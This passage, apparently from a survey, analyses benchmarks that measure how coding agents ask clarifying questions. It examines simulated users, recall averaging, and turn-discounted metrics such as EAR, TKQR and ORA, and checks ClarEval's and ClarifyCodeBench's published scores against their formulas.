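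The simulated user can also answer reasonable questions that are not in the key, as in *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on writing database queries. A language model first classifies each question as being about an ambiguity in the key, reasonable but not in the key, or improper, such as a request for the solution. The simulated user refuses improper questions and answers reasonable questions outside the key from the relevant part of the correct query. This is fairer to a careful agent, but the correct query also contains choices that a real user may not care about, and the agent can't tell those from real requirements.

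*SWE-Clar* avoids the matching problem by testing what the agent learned instead of what it asked. Li and colleagues wrote 512 questions about the clients' wishes for this test. The agent loses no marks for asking extra questions, and its wording matters only if the client misunderstands it. But an agent can get credit for guessing a requirement correctly.

### Default replies that mislead

A wrongly recorded miss can also lead the agent to write the wrong program. If ClarEval's lookup fails to recognize a question about sort direction, the simulated user replies that it has no specific requirement and asks for standard best practice. The agent may then reasonably choose ascending order when the hidden tests require descending.

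ClarifyCodeBench's reply is riskier because it states that the point is already clear. If the answer key for the earlier problem about the maximum of a mixed list didn't mention that only whole numbers count, a model that asked whether decimals count would be told there was no ambiguity, and would probably stop asking about the one requirement it was missing.

HiL-Bench replies "Irrelevant question" when a question is about the right topic but too broad. The reply contains no false information about the software, but the agent might conclude that the topic doesn't matter and stop asking about it, when it only needed to ask something more specific. Running the same agents with several different default replies would show how much the wording matters.

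*MultiVerse* (November 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks such as arranging a family dinner, has a simulated user that declines to answer questions its hidden information doesn't cover. A refusal leaves the matter open, which seems safer than telling the agent that there is no requirement. The simulated user can also correct a wrong value that the agent states, if there is still time to change the result. So an agent that writes "I'll sort from smallest to largest" could learn, without asking, that the user wants the opposite. In ClarEval, an agent that states an assumption and writes its code ends the conversation before anyone can correct the assumption.

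### Vague questions and several questions at once

A simulated user can also give away too much. If an agent asks, "Is there anything else I should know?", a language model that plays the user and has the full task may list every missing requirement. The agent then gets credit for finding gaps it never noticed. In HumanEvalComm, the simulated user sometimes did this even after replies that contained no question, which Wu and Fard call false recovery.

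Scripted replies reduce this problem. ClarEval's lookup table gives no useful answer to "Can you provide more details?", and HiL-Bench rejects questions that raise a general topic without identifying the gap. But with keyword matching, a message that lists common topics, such as "Any preferences on input format, sort order, duplicates or edge cases?", could match several triggers even if the agent hadn't read the request carefully.

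Suppose an agent asks, "Ascending or descending, and what should I return for an empty list?" ClarEval's measures allow credit for both items in one turn, while ClarifyCodeBench's instructions forbid asking about both in one message. HiL-Bench matches the message to at most one blocker, so the agent has to ask about the other separately. Le and colleagues used HiL-Bench's tasks but let one question count for several blockers, so their scores are not directly comparable with HiL-Bench's.

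Combined questions can also confuse the agent that asked them. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use apps on a person's behalf, found that some agents asked several questions in one step, then lost track of which reply belonged to which question and applied answers to the wrong question or ignored them. So even when a hit is recorded correctly, the agent may not use the answer properly.

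### Simulated users with more freedom

*Talk2Code*, a 2026 conference paper by Yang, Xie and colleagues, uses the same Llama model as HiL-Bench, but has it play a user instead of matching questions to an answer key. The benchmark has six characters at three levels of expertise, from a product manager new to programming to a senior developer. The simulated user is given the problem description and the reference answer, and writes its own replies for up to ten turns.

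The simulated user's character affects the results. GPT-4o's programs passed all the tests on 30% of tasks with simulated novices, 33% with intermediate users and 36% with experts. DeepSeek-R1's passed on 33%, 37% and 39%. The opening requests also differ between characters, so the replies may not account for the whole gap.

Unlike a lookup table, Talk2Code can show that an agent copes badly with inexperienced users. But it has no list of missing requirements to match questions against, so its scores don't show which gaps the agent found. Instead, GPT-4o rates the conversations for qualities such as question design and cognitive load, and other measures compare the agent's messages with the reference answer. The simulated users can also give odd, unhelpful replies. When an agent asked whether one user's tools could handle XML, a data format, the user described them as "readily available to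 support my XML quest".

Some newer simulated users are more like working developers. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) based its characters on messages from real SWE-chat sessions. Its simulated developer can search the agent's files and inspect its changes, so it could notice a wrong assumption that the agent never mentioned. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated session in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic, but it doesn't show that the simulated user's replies are correct.

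Such mistakes can be common when a simulated user has few restrictions. *MultiVerse* cites tests in which the simulated user from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, made errors in 40–47% of conversations. A version with more restrictions, used for a new set of telecom tasks, made errors in 16%.

The choice of model behind the simulated user can also affect results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on that model. *AppWorld-UL* found less variation for an agent using GPT-5.5, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on its two measures. But a standard deviation is normally smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the two results differ less than they appear to.

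### What real people would answer

The most extensive comparison with people, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), also uses τ-bench. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative, giving more information at the start and objecting less often when a conversation went wrong. If the same is true in coding, a free-form simulated user would leave an agent with less to ask about than a real one would. The simulated authors in Le and colleagues' study were also cooperative, accepting 93.6% to 98.5% of the assistant's questions, and a busy developer might dismiss many more.

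These differences have no simple correction. Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Estimates of agents' performance based on simulated users were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones.

Real users also don't know everything. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) looked at which questions a person reporting a software bug could plausibly answer. They removed information from 500 bug reports and had two models write questions about them. GPT-5 then classed a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer, and as unanswerable otherwise. A user can answer "What URL appears in the error message?" by looking at the screen, but "What internal error handling logic failed?" requires knowledge of the code that the user probably doesn't have. Vijayvargiya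 and colleagues acknowledge that the original report is only a rough guide to what its writer knew, since people may know more than they write down or less than the report suggests.

A scripted user knows the answer to every question in the key, however technical the wording. Suppose an agent asks the shop owner from the earlier example, "Do you need a stable sort?", meaning one that keeps orders with equal amounts in their original sequence. If the key covers ties, a good judge will record a hit and return the answer. A real shop owner may not understand the question, but could easily answer, "If two orders have the same amount, should the older one stay first?"

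## Recall: how many of the missing requirements the agent asks about

Suppose three agents receive the sorting request, and the answer key lists its four missing premises: the sort direction, the data type, how to handle ties, and how to handle an empty list.

- Agent A asks about the direction, then writes the code.
- Agent B asks about all four items in one message, then writes the code.
- Agent C asks about the direction, then which version of Python the user has, then the data type, ties and the empty list, with one question per message.

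Agent A has a recall of 1/4, or 0.25. Agents B and C each have a recall of 4/4, or 1. C's question about the Python version does not change its recall because the version is not in the key.

ClarEval has three measures of this kind:

premise identification rate = premises the agent identifies in its first reply ÷ premises missing from the task

missing premises recall = premises the agent clarifies by the end of the dialogue ÷ premises missing from the task

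key question coverage = key questions the agent asks ÷ key questions in the answer key

ClarEval reports key question coverage separately for the first reply and the whole dialogue. If each premise has one key question, the three agents score as follows.

| Agent | Premise identification rate | Missing premises recall | Key question coverage, first reply | Key question coverage, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
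| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

A and C get the same score if only the first reply counts, even though C later finds every missing requirement. Scoring the whole dialogue instead gives C the same score as B, even though C sends five messages and asks an unnecessary question.

### Averaging by task or by premise

A benchmark also has to combine its tasks into one score. It can calculate recall for each task and average the results, which gives every task the same weight. Or it can divide the number of missing requirements the agent asked about across all tasks by the total number missing, so that tasks with more missing requirements count more.

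Suppose a test consists of the sorting request and a shorter task with one missing premise. Agent A finds one premise in each. Agent D finds three in the sorting request and none in the shorter task.

| Agent | Sorting request | Shorter task | Average by task | Average by premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 | (0.75 + 0) / 2 = 0.375 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

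Agent A has the higher recall when the average is taken over tasks, but the lower recall when it is taken over missing premises. Averaging over premises gives more weight to tasks with many missing premises, so it favors agents that do well on those tasks, while averaging over tasks favors agents that do well on tasks with few.

On ClarifyCodeBench, whose tasks have one to three gaps each, an agent that found exactly one gap in every task would have a recall of 72% by task but 61% by premise.

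Researchers combine results across tasks in different ways. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate recall on ClarifyCodeBench over all the key questions together, which gave 14% to 32% for four newer models with the benchmark's standard prompt. They average by task for another score that rewards early questions. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues aggregate recall over each of two domains, software and databases, and report 14% to 61%.

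### ClarEval's results for eleven systems

ClarEval instructed every system to ask about unclear requests rather than guess. The table shows the results, published in March 2026, in order of missing premises recall. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| System | Key question coverage, first reply | Key question coverage, whole dialogue | Premise identification rate | Missing premises recall |
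|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Coder | 0.867 | 0.529 | 0.661 | 0.951 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.847 | 0.754 | 0.629 | 0.930 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.852 | 0.633 | 0.631 | 0.823 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.792 | 0.675 | 0.588 | 0.796 |
| o3 | 0.794 | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.791 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.626 | 0.557 | 0.748 |
| "O4" (probably o4-mini) | 0.774 | 0.538 | 0.544 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.855 | 0.544 | 0.622 | 0.643 |
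| Qwen3-Coder | 0.816 | 0.668 | 0.592 | 0.640 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 0.833 | 0.376 | 0.588 | 0.396 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 0.817 | 0.427 | 0.535 | 0.385 |

In the last column, GPT-5 Coder clarified about 95% of the missing premises and CodeLlama-70B about 39%. Aider and Codex are harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Both ran GPT-5 here, but Codex scored almost twice as high, so the harness may greatly affect the score.

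The two whole-dialogue measures rank different systems first. GPT-5 Coder is first in missing premises recall, at 95%, but ninth in key question coverage, at 53%, where Claude Opus 4.1 leads. It is unclear why GPT-5 Coder's two scores differ so much. A single question may sometimes bring out several premises, or the two measures may count different things. ClarEval describes key question coverage as a measure of understanding the user's intent, and missing premises recall as a measure of recovering technical details.

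For all eleven systems, key question coverage is lower over the whole dialogue than in the first reply. This can't happen within one conversation, because the whole dialogue includes the questions asked in the first reply. The two columns presumably come from separate runs or from different ways of counting.

If the two scores come from different tests, a drop between them doesn't show that an agent got worse as the conversation went on. That would undermine ClarEval's claim that the scores for Aider and CodeLlama drop steeply because these agents handle context poorly over several turns.

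### Errors in ClarEval's paper

Some of the paper's claims conflict with its tables. The text gives GPT-5 Coder a lead of about 20 points in premise identification, but the lead in the main table is 3 points (0.661 against 0.631 for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

The 0.661 may be a mistake. ClarEval has equal numbers of items for its three types of incomplete request, so a system's overall score should be the plain average of its scores on the three types. This holds for the other ten systems' premise identification rates. GPT-5 Coder scored 0.830 on missing goals, 0.661 on missing premises and 0.810 on ambiguous terminology, which average 0.767. The main table seems to give its score on missing premises as its overall score. With 0.767 instead, the lead would be about 14 points.

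Claude Opus 4.1 has a smaller discrepancy. Its missing premises recall is 0.930 in the main table, but the average of its scores by type is 0.907. It ranks second with either figure.

Two of the tables that break down scores by type contain identical numbers, although one is labeled key question coverage and the other premise identification rate, both for the first reply. The numbers match the overall premise identification rates for ten of the eleven systems, so the key question coverage label is probably wrong and the real breakdown of that measure is missing. The text discusses figures that may have come from the missing breakdown, such as 0.945 for GPT-5 Coder on missing goals, where the printed table has 0.830.

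The paper also argues that asking well in a first reply and asking well over a dialogue are distinct skills. Part of its evidence is that Aider ranks second in key question coverage in the first reply but tenth over the dialogue. However, the main table ranks Aider sixth in the first reply and last over the dialogue.

The other piece of evidence is a correlation of 0.32 between first-reply and whole-dialogue performance, which the paper calls statistically significant (p < 0.05). With eleven systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant at that level. The main table also gives different values:

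| First-reply measure | Whole-dialogue measure | Correlation across the eleven systems |
|---|---|---|
| Key question coverage | Key question coverage | 0.02 |
| Premise identification rate | Missing premises recall | 0.59 |

Neither correlation is significant, although the second is close. The second barely changes with the corrected figures for GPT-5 Coder and Claude Opus 4.1. The skills seem unrelated on one pair of measures and seem to go together on the other, and eleven systems are too few to tell which is right.

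ClarEval also concludes that ambiguous terminology is the hardest type of gap to clarify, but its whole-dialogue results don't show this. Across the eleven systems, missing premises recall averages 0.711 for missing goals, 0.704 for missing premises and 0.710 for ambiguous terminology. Five systems did best on ambiguous terminology and four did worst on it. The averages for key question coverage are almost as close, from 0.571 to 0.585.

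The large differences between systems remain after these checks. GPT-5 Coder and Claude Opus 4.1 clarified more than 90% of the premises, while CodeLlama-70B and Aider with GPT-5 clarified less than 40%. With 2,250 items, differences of 50 points are very unlikely to be due to chance. The bottom two systems also rank last in key question coverage over the dialogue. The order near the top is less certain because it depends on the measure. The claims about separate skills and the hardest type of gap need better evidence.

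### Which gaps the models notice

ClarifyCodeBench has finer categories, and its results differ much more by type. Fang and colleagues report hit rates by type for five models running without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B.

| Type of gap | Hit rates, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 100% for DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o; 0% for Qwen |
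| Units | 66.7% for DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o; 0% for Qwen |
| Collection semantics | At most 16.7% for any model |
| Comparison rules | At most 12.5% for any model |
| Ordering and atomicity | 0% for Gemini, GPT-4o and Qwen; above 0% for DeepSeek and Claude |

Fang and colleagues suggest that models do better when the missing information is an explicit, local constraint, and worse when they have to infer hidden behavior. This seems plausible, because a programmer who has to print a decimal number will soon wonder how many places to show. But the rule for comparing equal amounts in the sorting request may not come up until the programmer imagines two orders with the same amount. Agent A fits this pattern by asking about direction but not ties.

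The figures may be very imprecise, though, because some types have few gaps. A rate of 12.5% could be 1 hit out of 8 comparison rules, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 53%. A rate of 66.7% could be 2 hits out of 3 gaps about units, which would be compatible with anything from about 9% to 99%. The general pattern is more believable than any single rate because scores were low on three different types.

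### When a task has several gaps

When a ClarifyCodeBench task had more than one gap, models rarely asked about all of them. On tasks with a single gap, DeepSeek-V3.2 asked the key question 30% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27%. On tasks with two gaps, the best model, Gemini, asked about both only 8% of the time, and several models were near zero. On tasks with three gaps, almost no model ever asked about all three.

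Fang and colleagues conclude that clarification gets much harder as the number of gaps grows. Finding all the gaps does get harder, but each gap doesn't necessarily become harder to notice. If Gemini had a 27% chance of noticing each gap, regardless of the others, it would find both gaps in 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%, of the two-gap tasks, which is close to its actual 8%. For three gaps, the same calculation gives 2%, or about one of the 51 three-gap tasks.

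Gemini's result could occur even if extra gaps don't make each one harder to find, because a model that usually misses one gap will nearly always miss at least one of several. To show that extra gaps do have this effect, researchers would need to compare recall per gap on tasks with one, two and three gaps, preferably using the same gaps each time. For example, they could test whether an agent asks about the sort direction less often when the sorting request also leaves out the data type.

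The limit of one question per message, which ruled out Agent B's approach, may also have contributed. To find two gaps, a model had to read the first reply and then decide to ask again instead of writing code. The models were not running out of turns, since the six-round limit left room for three questions.

### Newer agents on real projects

More recent agents have asked about most of the missing requirements in some tests. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 49 problems from real customer projects, such as planning warehouse storage and forecasting electricity prices. A simulated customer answered questions for up to 30 rounds, and the agents had instructions to gather missing information before starting work.

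The engineers who did the original projects listed 266 requirements that came up in discussions with the customers and that an agent could not work out from the request and data. The requests already lacked these requirements, so nobody had to remove them. In one case, the customer wanted each warehouse stack to hold one type of product where possible, but the request didn't mention that different batches of the same product also counted as mixed.

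Five language models judged whether the customer's answers to the agent's questions would reveal each requirement. A requirement counted only if at least three models agreed that it would be revealed, and a question that only touched on the topic was not enough. Two human experts checked a sample and agreed with the panel on 95% and 93% of the items they were sure about. Li and colleagues calculated recall for each run and then averaged the runs, so each requirement counted for more in projects with fewer requirements.

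| Model | Harnesses tested | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 83.6–84.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 70.6–75.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 | 68.2–69.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 66.8–67.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 55.1–65.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 55.0–57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 44.9–47.1% |

In FDE-Bench, changing the harness moved a model's recall by at most about 10 points, while the best and worst models were about 40 points apart. In ClarEval, by contrast, GPT-5 scored 35 points higher in Codex than in Aider. It is unclear why the harness mattered less in FDE-Bench. Both benchmarks told their systems to ask, so FDE-Bench's instruction to clarify first may not explain the difference.

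Most of these agents behaved like agent B. The first exchange accounted for 91% to 99% of the requirements they eventually covered. Average recall was slightly higher for missing requirements (66.3%) than for ambiguous ones (60.5%), but the ambiguous items came from only 30 of the projects, so the gap could reflect differences between projects. Recall was highest for contradictions (77.5%), but there were only five of them.

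Even an agent with GPT-6 Astra's recall would often miss at least one requirement. A typical project had about five hidden requirements, and an agent with an independent 85% chance of asking about each one would ask about all five about 44% of the time.

### From asking a question to knowing the answer

The judges in FDE-Bench saw the agent's questions but not the customer's replies, so Agent B would get full recall for its four questions even if the user answered only two. Real users may well skip some questions when they receive several at once.

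*SWE-Clar*, the benchmark based on freelance software jobs, measures the share of initially hidden requirements that the client fully disclosed by the end of the conversation. Li and colleagues used a model to help determine whether the client's replies had revealed all the important parts of each requirement. The averages for the nine models tested ranged from 33.6% to 53.7%. These averages exclude conversations with an unusually high or low number of questions.

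These figures are lower than most of FDE-Bench's, but the standard is stricter. If the full rule for the sorting request is "largest first, with refunds at the end", an agent that asks only about direction may hear "largest first" and never learn about the refunds. *SWE-Clar* would record this as a partial disclosure, which gets no credit in these averages. The client also answered only what was asked, so an agent had to ask precisely or broadly enough to get the whole rule.

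Some agents then misunderstood or forgot part of what the client told them. When Li and colleagues quizzed them on requirements the client had fully disclosed, the agents got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong, depending on the model, and another 2.4% to 14.9% only partly right. GPT-6 Astra answered about 94% completely, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which often left out a detail, answered about 82% completely. A recall score based only on the questions agents ask would not count these errors.

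## Turns: how the length of the clarification dialogue is scored

Agents B and C from the sorting example have the same recall, but B sends the user one message and C sends five. ClarEval has two measures that reflect this difference, average turns to clarify (ATC) and efficiency-adjusted recall (EAR). ClarifyCodeBench has two others, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) and optimal round adherence (ORA). A lower score is better for ATC, while a higher score is better for the other three, with 1 being the best.

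| Agent | Turns | Recall | ATC | EAR | TKQR | ORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks about one premise, then writes code | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 |
| B: asks about all four in one message | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| C: asks five questions, one per message | 5 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1 |

A and B score the same on ATC and TKQR, although A missed three of the four requirements. On ORA, C gets a perfect score and the other two are far behind. Only EAR ranks B first, C second and A third, the order most users would probably choose.

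### Average turns to clarify

Li and colleagues calculate ATC from the turn in which the agent resolved each premise:

ATC = sum of those turn numbers ÷ number of premises resolved

A and B resolved everything they asked about in turn 1, so both score 1. C resolved the sort direction in turn 1, asked about the Python version in turn 2, and resolved the other three premises in turns 3, 4 and 5. Its ATC is (1 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3.25.

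The formula counts only the premises that the agent resolves. If the agent resolves none in a task, the ATC is undefined and the task drops out of the average. An agent that finds one obvious gap and starts coding therefore looks as fast as one that resolves every premise at once.

Despite its name, ATC also doesn't measure the length of the dialogue. If C had asked the Python question last, its ATC would have been 2.5 with the same five turns. Questions asked after the last resolved premise don't affect ATC.

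Both problems matter when reading ClarEval's results from March 2026, shown here from fastest to slowest.

| System | ATC | Missing premises recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Coder | 1.493 | 0.951 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 1.576 | 0.396 |
| "O4" (probably o4-mini) | 1.576 | 0.712 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 1.602 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.645 | 0.640 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1.681 | 0.748 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.719 | 0.823 |
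| o3 | 1.771 | 0.791 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.772 | 0.796 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.900 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.396 | 0.643 |

Aider and CodeLlama-70B are among the four fastest systems but have the lowest recall. Claude Opus 4.1 has the second-highest recall but is the second slowest. GPT-5 Coder is the only system that leads in both speed and recall.

Qwen2.5-Coder needed nearly 60% more turns on average than GPT-5 Coder to clarify premises. Li and colleagues write that both models clarified the same set, but GPT-5 Coder's average covers 95% of the premises and Qwen2.5-Coder's covers 64%. If the premises that only GPT-5 Coder found were harder and came up later, the gap on the shared premises would be larger.

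The paper also concludes that questioning speed depends on the model, not on the type of gap. This fits GPT-5 Coder, whose ATC stayed between 1.42 and 1.60 across the three types, and Qwen2.5-Coder, whose ATC stayed between 2.34 and 2.49. It fits less well with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 1.539 turns for missing goals and 1.885 for missing premises.

### Efficiency-adjusted recall

EAR counts every missing premise, including those the agent never resolved, and gives less credit for later turns:

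EAR = sum of 1 / log₂(turn + 1) over the resolved premises ÷ number of missing premises

| Turn in which the agent resolves the premise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0 |

Agent A gets 1/4 = 0.25 and B gets 4/4 = 1. C gets (1 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39) / 4 = 0.58. The discount comes from research on search engines, where a relevant result is worth less the further down the list it appears.

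How fast the credit should fall is a matter of judgment. An agent that asked about three of the four premises in its first message and never asked about the fourth would score 0.75, well above C. But if the fourth premise was the sort direction, the agent's program might well sort the wrong way, and most users would rather have answered C's five questions.

ClarEval's published EAR scores don't follow this formula. The table labels them approximate, and all eleven match a shortcut that puts the average turn into the discount:

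recall ÷ log₂(ATC + 1)

For GPT-5 Coder, this gives 0.951 / log₂(2.493) = 0.722, the published score. The shortcut gives too low a result whenever an agent resolves premises in different turns. If an agent resolves one premise in turn 1 and another in turn 3, the credits are 1 and 0.50, so the EAR is 0.75. The shortcut uses the average turn, 2, for which the credit is only 0.63. Its result is lower because the credit falls steeply at first and then levels off, so resolving one premise a turn earlier than average adds more credit than resolving another a turn later removes. For agent C, the shortcut gives 0.48 instead of 0.58.

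Calculating the true scores would require the turn for every resolved premise, but the averages are enough to set limits on them. Turns are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so an average of 1.493 can come from a mixture of turns 1 and 2 at one extreme, or of turns 1 and 5 at the other. If every resolved premise has equal weight, the limits for five of the systems are as follows.

| System | Published EAR | Possible range of the true EAR |
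|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Coder | 0.722 | 0.78–0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.605 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.570 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.456 | 0.49–0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.365 | 0.37–0.51 |

All five published scores are below the lowest possible true score. GPT-5 Coder probably still comes first, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.1, which Li and colleagues put at about 19%, could be twice that or zero. The two Claude models could also swap ranks.

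### Turn-discounted key question rate

TKQR uses the same discount, but Fang and colleagues compare the agent with an ideal agent instead of dividing by the number of missing premises. A turn counts as a hit if the agent asks a key question it has not asked before.

TKQR = total credit for the agent's hits ÷ total credit for an ideal agent's hits

The ideal agent asks a new key question in every turn until none are left. C had hits in turns 1, 3, 4 and 5, worth 2.32 in total. The ideal agent would have hits in turns 1 to 4, worth 2.56, so C scores 2.32 / 2.56 = 0.90.

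The score is flawed because it gives the ideal agent only as many turns as the real one used. Agent A stopped after one turn, and the ideal agent would also have had one hit in one turn, so A scores 1/1. Agent B also scores 1/1, but for a different reason. A turn is either a hit or not, so the four questions B asked in its one turn count as a single hit.

Stopping C at different points shows the effect most clearly. The last column shows the score if the ideal agent always has enough turns to ask all four key questions.

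| C stops after | Premises found | TKQR as published | TKQR with a full-length ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Turn 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Turn 3 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Turn 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Turn 5 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

C would get its highest score under the published formula by asking about the direction and then guessing the rest. With the full-length ideal, every new premise raises the score. That change would not help B, whose single hit would be worth 0.39. So a benchmark that allows several questions per message would also have to count several hits per turn.

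TKQR does not penalize a model for stopping early, but a model that asks nothing gets 0/0, which the benchmark presumably counts as zero. For a model that never asks more than one question per task, TKQR is the share of tasks on which that question is a hit. The failure to penalize early stopping has no effect on ClarifyCodeBench tasks with a single gap. On the others, a model that asks one key question and stops scores 1. It would score 0.61 with two gaps or 0.47 with three if it were compared with an ideal dialogue that covered every gap.

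TKQR can diverge more from recall in longer interviews. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about 101 planned websites, which had an average of 6.3 hidden requirements each. The models asked one question per turn for up to 20 turns. Each model did the interviews twice, once with step-by-step reasoning before each question and once without.

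| Model | Reasoning first? | Turns | Recall | TKQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 11.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 5.73 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 19.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 8.12 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

With reasoning, DeepSeek found about 40% fewer requirements but got a higher TKQR. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes questioning more efficient without reliably making it more complete. For GPT-5.2, the gain in efficiency is probably real. Its interviews were shorter with reasoning but usually still had more turns than requirements, so the ideal agent's total hardly changed and the higher score must have come from finding requirements earlier. DeepSeek's shorter interviews often had fewer turns than requirements, which lowers the ideal agent's total and may explain part of the rise in its score.

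These figures are weak evidence, though, because some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 has a recall of 0.07 and a TKQR of 0.28 over about six turns. A single hit on the first turn of a six-turn interview usually scores about 0.30, so Claude would have needed a first-turn hit in roughly nine out of ten interviews to reach 0.28. Those hits alone would put its recall at about 0.15, rather than the reported 0.07.

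The most recent TKQR results on ClarifyCodeBench come from the October 2026 tests of *CONTRA*. This method drafts many possible questions, then drops those already answered in the request and those whose answers don't seem to change what the program does. It then picks from the rest one at a time, taking the user's replies into account, and determines when to stop.

| Model | TKQR with the standard prompt | TKQR with CONTRA |
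|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.34 | 0.45 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5, which scored 0.21 in July. The two tests are not quite comparable, because the October models ran with low reasoning effort and could ask at most five questions.

Fang and colleagues also tested CONTRA with parts removed. With GPT-5-mini, removing the final step, which picks the next question or stops, raised recall from 34.6% to 36.7% but lowered TKQR from 0.34 to 0.31. Removing the check on the program's behavior raised recall to 38.9% and TKQR to 0.37. They infer that finding more key questions does not ensure that an agent asks them early. This is true, but stopping early can raise TKQR by itself, so some of the final step's benefit may come from how TKQR is calculated.

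### Optimal round adherence

ORA ignores what the agent asks and looks only at the number of rounds, which is the ClarifyCodeBench word for turns. Fang and colleagues set the ideal at one more than the number of key questions, and the score falls along a bell curve on either side:

ORA = exp(−(rounds − ideal)² / 2σ²), where σ ≈ 0.425 × ideal

The value of σ is set so that an agent scores 0.5 when its number of rounds differs by half from the ideal number. The sorting request has four key questions, so the ideal is five rounds. Agent C asked questions in five rounds and scores 1. Agents A and B each fell four rounds short and score 0.17.

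C would also have scored 1 if all five questions had been about the Python version. This matters less because Fang and colleagues intend ORA to be read with TKQR, which does depend on what the agent asks.

The extra round is a bigger problem. Fang and colleagues explain it as the step in which the model stops asking and writes code, but they define the agent's rounds to include only those in which it asks a question. An agent that asked the four key questions one by one and then wrote the program would have four rounds, one short of the ideal five. It would score 0.90, less than C, which wasted a question. A perfect agent would score 0.5 on a task with one gap and average only 0.64 across all 419 tasks.

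The published results suggest that the benchmark uses a different rule. The table shows the July 2026 figures. A model that asked one question per gap would average 1.65 turns.

| Model | Turns per task | TKQR | ORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
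| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's published ORA of 0.22 is higher than the published formula allows. Under that formula, a task on which the agent asks no questions scores 0.06, regardless of how many gaps it has. Claude averaged 0.29 turns, so its ORA could be at most about 0.20, and only if it asked exactly two questions on some single-gap tasks and none on any others. The version with extended reasoning has the same problem, with a published score of 0.20 and a limit of about 0.18.

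Counting the coding step as a round for the agent as well doesn't fit either, because a model that never asked anything would then average 0.38, higher than every published score except DeepSeek's. Claude's scores do fit an ideal equal to the number of key questions, without the extra round. The paper also uses that number when it reports how far each model was from the required number of turns. The paper doesn't link to the benchmark's code, so these figures are the best guide to how Fang and colleagues counted rounds. With the number of key questions as the ideal, a perfect one-at-a-time agent scores 1, C scores 0.84, and A and B score 0.21.

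B still scores poorly because ORA assumes one question per round. That assumption makes sense within ClarifyCodeBench, whose instructions forbid B's message. But using ORA to compare ordinary coding agents would penalize an agent for asking several questions in one message.

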